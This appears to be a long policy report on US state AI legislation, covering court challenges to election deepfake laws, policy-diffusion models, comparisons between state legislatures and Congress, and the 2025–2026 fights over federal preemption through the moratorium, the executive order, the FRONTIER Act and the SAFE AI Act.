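### Election deepfakes in court

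On September 17, 2024, Newsom signed two laws on election deepfakes. AB 2839 banned people from knowingly and with malice spreading certain deceptive election material in the 120 days before an election. AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label such material. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign ad with a fake voice of Kamala Harris, sued the same day.

Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 two weeks later. He accepted that deepfakes posed significant risks, but wrote that the law "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel" and stifles humor and debate. In August 2025 he struck it down permanently under the First Amendment.

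The judge stopped AB 2655 on different grounds. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and Mendez ruled that it overrode California's law for the platforms that had sued, X and Rumble. He didn't decide whether AB 2655 also violated free speech. A state could therefore fix the speech problem and still be unable to make platforms remove a fake video. California appealed, and both sides had filed briefs by March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* from HLLI, the legal group that represents Kohls.

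A federal court also struck down Hawaii's law. That left 29 states with election deepfake laws in effect by August 2026, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Hawaii has since banned ads that use deepfakes of people without their consent, and California now relies on a broader law that requires disclosure of AI-generated images.

Most of the remaining laws may be safer in court because they require labels rather than impose bans. R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* argued that a narrow disclosure rule would have a better chance in court than a ban. Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas ban deceptive election deepfakes even with a label, by MultiState's count, so their laws are the most vulnerable. Election deepfake laws have had support from both parties wherever they have passed, according to Public Citizen's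 *Tracker*, but public support doesn't protect the bans in court.

A federal court refused to block a California law that requires AI developers to publish general information about their training data, Engine reported. Rules that make companies disclose facts about their products seem more likely to survive in court than rules about what voters may say.

### Few laws to enforce yet

Many of the strongest laws haven't taken effect. New York's frontier rules and Colorado's new law begin in January 2027, and the Illinois audits begin a year later. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and relies on companies to report their own incidents, so a lack of penalties could mean either that developers are complying or that the state can't detect violations.

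In a rare example of enforcement, Pennsylvania's Board of Medicine accused a chatbot called "Emilie" of practicing medicine illegally, according to a headline in the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026). The rule against practicing medicine without a license is much older than chatbots, so the case supports the argument that existing law can already deal with some AI harms. A count of new AI laws therefore leaves out much of what states can do.

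### Does one company face fifty sets of rules?

Technology companies complain that the state laws conflict. The trade group CCIA (2026) said on December 1 that varying definitions, obligations and enforcement standards raise companies' costs and make it harder to develop new products. Engine made the same point about startups, since a small firm with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations and may not be able to afford a lawyer for each.

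David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, described fifty states "going in fifty different directions" and cited 1,200 AI bills. But those were bills introduced, not laws that companies had to follow. Hayden replied that few of the laws states have enacted regulate companies that develop or use AI. Many have other purposes. For example, 43 budget laws in 28 states paid for things like research, job training and wildfire forecasting.

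The conflict between state laws is small for frontier developers. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) emphasizes how much the two states' laws have in common. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours would normally meet both New York's deadline and California's 15-day deadline, except in emergencies. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar ones, and called the result "reverse federalism", in which a few large states set a standard for the whole country.

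The complaint is more convincing for chatbots. Legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Only some became law, but those differ on which products they cover, whether a company must check users' ages and who can sue. A language tutor with a friendly personality could be exempt in one state and count as a companion in another. Its maker could follow the strictest rule everywhere, but then a teenager in a state that requires no age check might have to prove her age because of another state's law.

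## Why can states act when Congress does not?

Passing a bill takes less agreement in most states than in Congress. During the 2026 sessions, one party controlled the governorship and the legislature in 39 states, according to MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates*. Republicans also controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress that year, but they needed Democratic votes to end debate on most bills in the Senate. In the states, a simple majority in each chamber is enough for practically every bill outside taxation, according to *State Supermajority Rules to Raise Revenues*, a guide from the think tank CBPP.

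The contrast will grow in January 2027. *GOP Lost Over 600 Legislative Seats* (Nichanian, 2026) reported that Democrats won full control of six more states (Arizona, Michigan, Minnesota, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin). That brings their total to 22, according to *Forget DC. Democrats will dominate state capitals in 2027* (Mathis, 2026). Just after the election, Republicans were on course for full control of 18, according to *75% of Americans could have a Democratic governor* (Pantazi, 2026). One party could then pass an AI law alone in 40 states, while in Washington a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president.

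Some state chambers have rules that resemble the Senate's, but Curry and Oldham (2024) found no sign that those rules empower minorities. In *Filibustering in the States*, they read the rules of all 99 chambers. A simple majority can end debate in 72 of them, while the other 27 require a supermajority or don't let members close debate at all. Using ten years of news coverage, 62,000 contested roll calls and 336 proposals that governors made in 2019, they found that the 27 chambers did not have more obstruction, broader coalitions or more failed proposals than the rest.

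A state senate's customs can matter more than its written rule for ending debate. Missouri's senators could have ended debate on a 2019 abortion bill by majority vote, but Democrats, with 10 of the 34 seats, won a concession by threatening a filibuster. South Carolina's rule worked like the U.S. Senate's in 2023, when supporters of a total abortion ban had a majority but lost four cloture votes.

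The Illinois audit law and Colorado's replacement law, among the most popular state AI laws, had nearly unanimous support. Both would have passed even if they had needed 60 percent of the vote, so majority rule doesn't explain their success. In Congress, bills with that much support have died because nobody scheduled a vote.

### Deadlines, hearings and bill limits

State legislatures often have to decide quickly. South Dakota's lawmakers cannot introduce bills after the 15th day of a 40-day session, according to *Do any Midwestern states require that all bills receive a legislative hearing* (2023), by CSG Midwest, a regional office of the Council of State Governments. More than three-quarters of state chambers set deadlines of some kind, and about half require committees to finish by a fixed date, according to *Presentation to the Legislative Process Reform Informational Meeting* (2018),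 by Erickson of the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves lawmakers of both parties.

A state chair who dislikes the Model Audit Act can still let it die, but the sponsor learns this within weeks and in most states can try again the next year. A chair in Congress can postpone the same bill for almost two years without rejecting it. Deadlines don't remove time pressure, though. Erickson noted that every legislature has a rush at the end of its session.

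Some states also limit a committee chair's power to block bills. In North Dakota, committees must hear every bill, and each one goes to the floor even if the committee recommends against it. In South Dakota, a third of a chamber's members can force a stalled bill out of committee, a procedure called a "smoke out." A discharge petition in the U.S. House needs a majority. Colorado's constitution requires committees to vote on the merits of each bill. The North Dakota Legislative Council's *Volume of Drafting Requests and State Workflow Processes* (2024), which relies partly on replies from legislative staff, lists 21 states that require a hearing for every bill and 29 that don't.

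These rules don't match the pattern of AI laws very well. California, New York and Illinois, the only states with broad rules for frontier developers, are all among the 29. State chairs can also block bills as readily as any in Congress. In Indiana's House in 2019, 56 percent of bills by the majority Republicans died in committee without a hearing, according to Indiana Public Broadcasting's *Assigned to House committee*. The figure for Democrats' bills was 90 percent, according to a companion page.

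The number of bills is probably not what holds Congress back. About 20 state chambers limit how many bills each member may introduce, which should leave more time for each bill. But California's limit for the 2025–26 session is 35 per member, or a maximum of 4,200 in total (Micheli 2025, *Maximum Number of Bills in the California Legislature*), while U.S. House members introduced only about 23 each in the 2023–24 Congress. New York's lawmakers introduced 24,284 bills over the same two years, more than those of any other state (MultiState 2024), and they still passed the RAISE Act the next year.

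Erickson noted that most state constitutions limit a bill to one subject. Congress can put an AI safeguard into a defense bill, but a state sponsor usually has to pass it as a separate law. States therefore pass more laws than Congress for the same amount of policy, so counting laws makes the gap between them look wider than it is.

States also have general authority to protect public safety and welfare, while Congress can use only the powers the Constitution gives it. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because it had too little to do with interstate commerce. A state ban would not have needed a link to interstate commerce. States already write most criminal law, license doctors, police consumer fraud and run public schools, so Virginia could cover fake nudes by extending a crime already in its code. This advantage hardly matters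 for frontier developers, because they sell nationwide and Congress clearly has the power to regulate them.

### Leaders and followers

States also learn from and copy one another, which political scientists call policy diffusion. Jack Walker's *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States* (1969) scored states by how early they adopted 88 programs, on subjects from welfare to highways. Large, wealthy states such as New York, Massachusetts and California tended to act first, and others took cues from leaders in their region. Walker mentioned that ten states copied a California law on retail prices so closely that they reproduced two serious typographical errors.

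Virginia Gray objected in 1973 that a state can lead on one subject and lag on another. State AI laws give some support to both Walker and Gray. The three states with frontier AI laws are all large and wealthy, as Walker would expect. But the state of Virginia, which was well down Walker's ranking, was among the first three with a deepfake law.

For two decades, researchers tended to study either a state's own characteristics or the influence of other states. Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry used event history analysis to combine the two in a 1990 study of state lotteries. *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* (Mallinson and Jansa, 2025) explains the method. The data include each state once a year until it adopts the policy. The states that have not yet adopted it are the "risk set", and the model estimates each one's chance of adopting the policy that year, called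 the hazard.

Four states, for example, had laws on election deepfakes by late 2023, according to *Election Integrity and the First Amendment*, a law review note. Twenty-one had them by January 2025, and 28 a year later.

- In 2024 the risk set was 46 states, and 17 of them adopted a law, so the yearly chance was 17 in 46, or 37 percent.
- In 2025 the risk set was 29 states, and 7 adopted a law, so the chance fell to 24 percent.

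The most willing states may have acted early, or interest may have faded after the presidential election. The spread of laws on sexual deepfakes didn't slow down. In 2025, 14 of the 18 states that still lacked such a law passed one.

To include a neighbor's influence, researchers let the yearly chance depend on the share of bordering states that already have the law. Suppose a state has four neighbors, none with a law on election deepfakes, and a 10 percent chance of adopting one this year. Its odds are 1 to 9. A standard model adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of those odds as the share of neighbors with the law rises:

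log(odds) = −2.2 + 3 × (share of neighbors with the law)

The coefficient of 3 is roughly what Mallinson and Jansa found for lotteries. If one of a state's four neighbors passes the law, the share of neighbors with the law rises from 0 to 0.25, and the log odds that the state passes it rise by 0.75. That multiplies the odds by about 2.1, raising the state's chance from about 10 percent to 19 percent.

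| Neighbors with the law | Chance of adopting this year |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 10% |
| 1 of 4 | 19% |
| 2 of 4 | 33% |
| 3 of 4 | 51% |
| 4 of 4 | 69% |

A large estimated effect of neighbors doesn't prove that states copied each other. Neighboring states resemble one another and may have reacted separately to the same scandal. Lotteries are also an unusually strong case of neighbor influence, since people can drive across a border to buy a ticket. Mallinson and Jansa ran similar models on 83 policies that at least 42 states had adopted, and found a statistically significant effect of neighbors at any stage for only 22 of them.

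*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Charles Shipan and Craig Volden, 2008) gives four reasons a policy might spread. Governments may learn that it worked elsewhere, compete for business, imitate a leader without checking the results, or give in to pressure from a higher level of government. The study found evidence for all four in smoking restrictions across the 675 largest American cities, and the effect of imitation faded soonest.

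### Do AI laws spread this way?

The most direct test so far found no sign that states were more likely to adopt an AI law after their neighbors or ideologically similar states had. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) used event history analysis to study state AI laws, drawing on 181 bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. States under full Democratic control were somewhat more likely to adopt AI laws, though the evidence was weak. Adoption was less likely when unemployment or inflation was high.

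The answer is probably different for particular safeguards. Parinandi and colleagues counted any AI law, so their main model stopped tracking Utah after its 2020 partnership between universities and companies, even though that law contained no safeguards. Copying should be easier to detect among laws that do the same thing. The inflation result is also fragile, because inflation was a single national figure each year and anything else that changed nationwide over those few years could have produced the same pattern.

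Mallinson and Jansa warn against drawing firm conclusions from early studies of how any policy spreads. Their estimates of neighboring states' influence varied widely until about 20 states had adopted a policy. Mallinson and a coauthor found in an early study that medical marijuana laws spread among ideologically similar states, but the pattern disappeared when they added later years of data.

Other evidence shows that state lawmakers look at each other's laws. In 2024 a Wyoming legislative committee received Wangen's *Survey of deep fake and synthetic media legislation*, a staff memo on what other states had done. In April 2025 Kuckuk (2025), also of NCSL, briefed Vermont lawmakers on election deepfakes. Kuckuk described adoption by 23 states in a few years as fast, but said that research hadn't clearly shown that labels on AI content work. Lawmakers could find out what other states had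 written, but few of those laws had been in force long enough for anyone to know whether they helped.

Imitation is easier to show in bills on frontier models. According to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, New York rewrote its RAISE Act to nearly match California's law, and a Massachusetts bill reproduced the California text. Bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah copied the idea but would also have required developers to publish plans for protecting children. A Michigan bill stayed closer to New York's original, stricter version.

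CCIA, a technology trade group, says in *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that legislators often borrow from other states. In early 2024 a director at BSA, a software trade group, saw "a lot of coordination" in the wording of deepfake bills, according to PYMNTS's *State-Level AI Legislation Balloons Amid Rise of Deepfakes*. But Fichtner and Strader examined 89 deepfake laws in 41 states and found that definitions and scope varied significantly. Both accounts can be right if legislators start from another state's text and then rewrite it.

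If lawmakers fear that companies will move to other states, they will probably be less willing to pass strict rules. That fear makes more sense for data centers than for safety rules, because a frontier developer has to follow New York's law if it offers its models there, wherever its offices are.

Federal pressure is the closest thing to coercion that states face. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws and to look into withholding broadband money, but he exempted laws on child safety. Brennen thinks the order may have steered states toward chatbot laws, although child safety would probably have drawn attention anyway. States that had passed AI laws by July 2026 had an average of $742 million in broadband money at stake, compared with $921 million for the others. Including California, which acted in September, would reverse the difference, so there is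 little sign that the threat determined which states acted.

### Model bills

Organizations have long written model bills for legislators to introduce in many states. In *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity identified more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation over eight years. More than 2,100 of them became law.

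By late 2024, a bipartisan group of 200 state lawmakers from 45 states had drafted a model AI bill, and observers expected versions of it in about a dozen states in 2025, according to MultiState's *The New Wave of Comprehensive Consumer Protection AI Bills*. A draft by Texas Republican Giovanni Capriglione previewed these bills and was broad, like Colorado's 2024 law.

The network could get the same idea introduced in many states, but it couldn't overcome the objections in each one. Texas narrowed its bill, Virginia's governor vetoed a similar one in 2025, and Colorado replaced its law before it took effect. Chatbot laws spread much faster, probably because a narrow bill about children is easier to copy and harder to oppose.

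### Fifty attempts

A simpler explanation is that there are fifty state legislatures and one Congress. Some states would pass a given safeguard even if every legislature were as slow as Congress, followed the same rules, and never copied another state's laws.

If each state legislature independently has a 2 percent chance of passing the Model Audit Act in a given year, the chance that all fifty fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 percent. The chance that at least one state passes it that year is therefore 64 percent. The table shows the same calculation for other yearly chances, along with five-year results for the states and for a Congress with the same yearly chance as a single state.

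| Yearly chance in each legislature | At least one state passes it within a year | Expected states with the law after five years | Congress still has no law after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 2 | 95% |
| 2% | 64% | 5 | 90% |
| 5% | 92% | 11 | 77% |
| 10% | 99% | 20 | 59% |

Laws for frontier developers fit this explanation well. Two states passed one in 2025 and a third did in 2026. Counting 50 states in the first year and the remaining 48 in the second, that is 3 laws in 98 chances, or about 3 percent per state per year. If Congress had the same chance each year, the probability that it would pass no such law in those two years would be 94 percent. Its failure to regulate frontier developers is therefore little evidence that it is slower than a typical state.

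Congress doesn't look unusual on deepfakes either. Nineteen states still had no law on election deepfakes in July 2026. At least 32 states already had laws on sexual deepfakes when Congress passed the Take It Down Act in April 2025, but at least four others still had none in January 2026. Some of the early state laws covered only images of children, so Congress may have been ahead of more than four states on fake nudes of adults.

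Having fifty legislatures could account for anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters of the AI laws that states enacted in 2025. States enacted 144 of their 1,208 AI bills that year. If they had enacted only 3 percent, the upper limit of Congress's rate in 2023 and 2024, they would have passed about 36 laws, a quarter of the real number. But Congress often folds one bill into another, which states can rarely do, and counting such bills roughly tripled the federal total in 2025. At triple the rate, or 9 percent, the states would have enacted about 109 laws, three-quarters of the real number. The lower estimate is safer because many state AI bills are minor and should pass more easily than a national safeguard.

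The calculation assumes that states act independently, and they don't. If the same companies oppose a bill everywhere and the states act together in ten blocs of five, a 2 percent chance per bloc gives an 18 percent chance of at least one law within a year, instead of 64 percent. After the first law passes, dependence makes further laws more likely, because other states can copy its text and cite it as an example.

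A constant yearly chance of passage also can't explain how fast deepfake laws spread. The number of states with laws on election deepfakes rose from 4 to 28 in two years. If each of the other 46 states had a 10 percent chance of acting each year, a high rate for any bill, only about nine would have acted in that time. Something made the states act at nearly the same time, whether copying, the 2024 election or the arrival of cheap tools for making fakes. Congress faced the same election and the same tools, but its bills on election deepfakes never reached a vote on final passage.

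## Why do federal AI bills keep getting stuck on state laws?

Every AI law a state passes makes a federal law harder to negotiate. A frontier developer that has to publish safety reports in California and New York and hire auditors in Illinois would like one national law to replace all three. To get it, the company may accept federal duties it would otherwise resist. Supporters of safeguards want a national law too, but they don't want to give up the state laws for something weaker.

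The two sides disagree about what should happen to state AI laws, but few people on either side object to having a federal law. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general, the officials who enforce most state AI laws, urged Congress to set up a comprehensive framework immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). By August 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026).

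### Why a good compromise can fall apart

Suppose Congress has four options on AI audits. The table shows how each side scores each option, with 10 as the best. The scores are invented, and neither side is really united.

| Outcome | Companies | Supporters of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Weak federal law that replaces state laws | 10 | 0 |
| Strong federal law that replaces state laws | 7 | 7 |
| No federal law; state laws stay | 4 | 4 |
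| Strong federal law on top of state laws | 0 | 10 |

Companies and supporters of AI safeguards both prefer a strong federal law that replaces state laws to no federal law, which gives them grounds for a deal. But companies would do even better if the federal law were weak, and supporters would do better if the state laws survived. Each side therefore has a reason to reopen the deal, and Congress offers many chances. Members can weaken the audit requirements or remove the preemption clause in a markup, on the floor or in a conference committee. After the bill passes, an agency can write weak rules while the states remain barred from acting. A later Congress could also restore the states' powers.

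Suppose supporters think the strong law has a chance p of ending up weak. The deal is then worth 7 × (1 − p) to them, and no deal is worth 4, so they should accept only if p is below 3/7, or about 43 percent. At 50 percent, the deal is worth 3.5, so they should refuse. Companies face the same limit on the chance that states get their powers back. A deal that both sides prefer to the current situation can therefore fail because one side doesn't trust it to last.

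New state laws affect the two sides differently. If the Illinois audits raise the score supporters give to having no federal law from 4 to 6, supporters should accept the deal only if p is below 1/7, or about 14 percent. The same audits make companies more eager for a deal, because it would now free them from more state requirements.

### The privacy bill of 2022

In July 2022, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act 53 to 2. The bill would have limited the personal data companies could collect, and it seemed to settle two disputes that had blocked earlier privacy bills. Democrats accepted preemption of most state privacy laws, and Republicans accepted a limited right for individuals to sue.

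Both votes against the federal privacy bill came from California Democrats, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán. California had the country's strongest general privacy law and a new agency to enforce it. Under the federal bill, Californians would have had to ask Congress for any stricter protection. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, said that September that the bill didn't guarantee the same protections as California's law, and the House never voted on it. The bill also faced opposition in the Senate, where Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak.

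Cantwell and the new Republican chair of Energy and Commerce, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, tried again in 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act. The 2022 bill had a section, highly valued by civil society groups, that prohibited discriminatory uses of personal data and required basic AI governance. The sponsors deleted it from their June draft, according to *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, but they kept the preemption of state laws. Supporters of the 2022 compromise had feared this kind of change, which came before the new bill reached a committee vote. The committee canceled its markup a week later, and the bill died with that Congress.

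### The moratorium and the defense bill

The first big attempt to block state AI laws, a ten-year moratorium in House Republicans' 2025 budget package, offered no federal rules in exchange. For supporters of safeguards, that is an even worse outcome than the weak law in the table. Hung (2026), in a Georgetown law journal, saw the moratorium as a threat to leave no room for any local voice.

The House passed the package by a single vote in May 2025. A budget bill can't be filibustered, but Senate rules require each provision to have a real effect on the budget. Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. He then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that exempted child safety laws and laws like Tennessee's protection of musicians' voices. Blackburn abandoned the compromise within about a day, and on July 1 the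 Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

The 99 votes against the moratorium make senators' opposition look stronger than it was. Cruz was among the 99, and once the moratorium had clearly lost, its supporters had no reason to defend it on the record. But Republican governors and attorneys general had also lobbied against it, and its supporters couldn't get even the 50 senators they needed, with the vice president breaking the tie.

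Republican leaders tried again that fall with the annual defense bill. House leaders were reported on November 17 to be considering the idea, and Trump promoted it online the next day, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), written for the Center for American Progress. Quinlan (2025) wrote in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were "again shopping" the language.

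Attaching preemption of state AI laws to the must-pass defense bill might have avoided a separate vote on it, but it also gave opponents a deadline and a single bill to target. Some Republicans wanted to let states keep laws that protect children or prevent fraud, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, and polls showed that few voters liked the plan. Leaders left preemption out of the final text in December.

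### The executive order

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. The order directed federal agencies to sue states, issue guidance on how existing federal statutes apply to AI, and attach conditions to federal money, according to *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. It didn't cancel any state law, which a president can't do alone. On January 9, 2026, Attorney General Pam Bondi set up a task force for the lawsuits.

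The order could also have changed the bargaining over a federal law. If states expect to lose in court or lose broadband grants, supporters of state laws have less to protect and might settle for a weaker federal law.

The lawsuits had a modest result. On April 9 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department joined the case. This was apparently the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request to block it, and xAI agreed to wait for the state to finish writing its rules, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The lawsuit may have hurried the legislature into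 replacing the law in May, but the governor had wanted a rewrite since 2024.

The threat to withhold money doesn't seem to have determined which states acted, and it didn't stop Illinois from passing the strictest frontier AI law yet.

### The White House asks Congress

In 2026 the White House set out what it wanted from Congress in a four-page framework. *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, welcomed it as an improvement because the White House had accepted that a national policy has to come through legislation. The commentary also read the framework as a concession that Congress wouldn't preempt all state AI laws in return for only a few child safety rules.

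Sen. Blackburn, who helped defeat the moratorium, had already offered a different trade. She was apparently willing to limit state laws if Congress replaced them with enough federal protections. Her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would give developers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm to users and require AI platforms to assess their risks regularly, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. The act's full name includes the words "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos".

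### The June draft

Obernolte had supported the moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026, according to Bullock's analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). Fear of the technology seems to have done more to win a Democrat's support than any pressure on the states.

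In June the two released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits. It would also have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal office that tests AI models, $100 million a year and the power to write binding rules. In exchange, Congress would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model for three years.

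Opposition came at once and from several directions:

- House Democrats' own AI commission refused to support the draft, and the AFL-CIO, the ACLU and ARI all opposed its preemption clause.
- ARI's president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake", Roll Call reported. ARI was already running ads in Massachusetts that urged Trahan to drop it.
- The Tech Oversight Project released surveys in which 63 percent of Trahan's constituents and 56 percent of Obernolte's opposed weakening their state's laws, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*, although the questions used the word "weaken".
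- Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, supported preemption but didn't get behind this draft.

The preemption clause was also broader than it looked. The draft defined "development" to include training a model and adjusting it afterward. Bullock argued that courts would ask what a state law does in practice, not just what it is called, citing *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). In that case, the Supreme Court treated California's ban on selling meat from pigs that couldn't walk as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate.

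A court could treat a state law that forbids chatbots to encourage self-harm as a rule on development, even though it appears to regulate a finished product, because a company might be able to comply only by retraining the model. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override parts of Texas's AI law and Colorado's replacement law too, and might override many states' chatbot laws for children. He concluded that the draft had the best federal safety rules anyone had proposed, but would do more harm than good as written.

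He also described a better trade, which he called one-to-one preemption. Congress would override state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports only where it adopted its own rules on those subjects. He predicted that most AI safety groups would support that or stay neutral.

### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors had nearly adopted Bullock's suggestion by July 23, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill's text (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) bars states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, and incident reports. Everything else, including rules for businesses that use AI, stays with the states.

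The federal duties grow with the size of the company. A developer with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements and pass a yearly audit, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A developer with $10 billion in such spending and revenue above $5 billion must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

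On this point the bill is stricter than any state's law, even Illinois's. A federal verifier could find a company's own policies inadequate, and would have 72 hours to alert the secretary of commerce to an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could then suspend the model, and a company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day.

Besides preemption, the bill would give companies procedural protections against federal restrictions on their models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model from the public without a prior hearing. The bill would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. An emergency order would expire after 45 days unless the secretary justified a longer one, and the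 company could demand a hearing.

Many critics of the June draft changed their minds. Bullock called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", according to *What They're Saying*, a collection of reactions published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The office chose which reactions to publish, but several of the people it quoted had criticized the draft weeks earlier, and most still wanted changes. Bullock thought passing the bill would be "a pretty heavy lift".

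ARI still opposed the preemption. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it also complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. State whistleblower protections would probably survive, since the bill doesn't list them among the subjects states can't regulate.

Three other problems remain in the July text:

- The preemption has no end date. The June draft would have blocked many more laws, but only for three years.
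- The preemption clause has no delay, while the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the main rules and might take longer. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements are ready.
- The clause on incident reports covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and the bill's definition of a developer isn't limited to frontier companies. A small company could argue that a state can't make it report a stolen model, even though the federal law wouldn't require a report either. A court might reject that argument because the clause's heading refers to frontier AI.

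States would also have a secondary role in enforcement. State attorneys general could sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day, but a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put theirs on hold. If the federal government brought a weak case, a state couldn't pursue a stronger one at the same time.

### A floor instead of a ceiling

That September, while Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating a Senate bill, 20 organizations sent Senate leaders their minimum terms, which were binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor. "Congress should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards," they wrote (ARI, 2026). The signers ranged from Public Citizen and Common Cause to the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

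On November 19, the day Trahan released the summary of her updated FRONTIER Act, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, bring in outside reviewers and let the government stop dangerous models in an emergency. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it would leave room for Utah's own safeguards, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office.

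| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July text | SAFE AI Act outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws that it would block | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model | New duties on developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | None that are stricter than federal law |
| For how long | Three years | No end date | Does not apply |
| Illinois audits | Blocked | Blocked | Stay |
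| California's law on disclosing training data | Blocked | Probably stays | Stays if stricter |

The SAFE AI Act is close to the option in the last row of the earlier table, which supporters of safeguards like best and companies like least. Its sponsors still have to give companies a reason not to fight it. One possible reason is protection from improvised federal orders, such as the order against Fable 5.

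### The case for one national rule

The strongest argument for a national rule is that states can't regulate AI well. Bullock noted that Illinois's auditors will work for the companies they audit, and a company can choose whichever auditor causes it the least trouble. A regulator could prevent this by licensing auditors and banning conflicts of interest, but the Illinois law doesn't give any agency clear power to write such rules. California's law has a similar weakness. Bullock's example was xAI, which complied by publishing a short, general framework, and the state had no realistic way to demand a better one.

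The federal government has far more technical staff than the states, long experience of writing complex rules and access to classified information about threats. It takes years to build an office that can judge an AI model, so Bullock wanted Congress to start before an emergency. The improvised order against Fable 5 suggests what happens without such an office. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, liked the FRONTIER Act because licensed verifiers can update their methods as models change, while changing technical standards in a statute takes another vote.

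Supporters also want to spare companies conflicting rules. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* presented the June draft as a single baseline amid a growing patchwork of state laws, and OpenAI wants a "consistent and repeatable approach" to testing, according to its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. This argument is still weak for frontier developers because the three state laws are so similar, but it would be stronger if ten states each required a different audit.

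There is a democratic argument too. If California's rules become the national standard, a Texan has to live with choices made by legislators she can't vote for.

### The case for state authority

The states' best evidence is that they have already passed laws. According to Bullock, Trahan and Obernolte took some of the June draft's transparency rules almost word for word from California's SB 53, so Congress had a model only because a state acted first. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), likewise described the states as laboratories whose laws could serve as a blueprint. It also found that the strictest state bills had failed and that only modest ones, close to what companies already did, had become law. Opponents of preemption sometimes defend state laws as if they were much tougher than they are.

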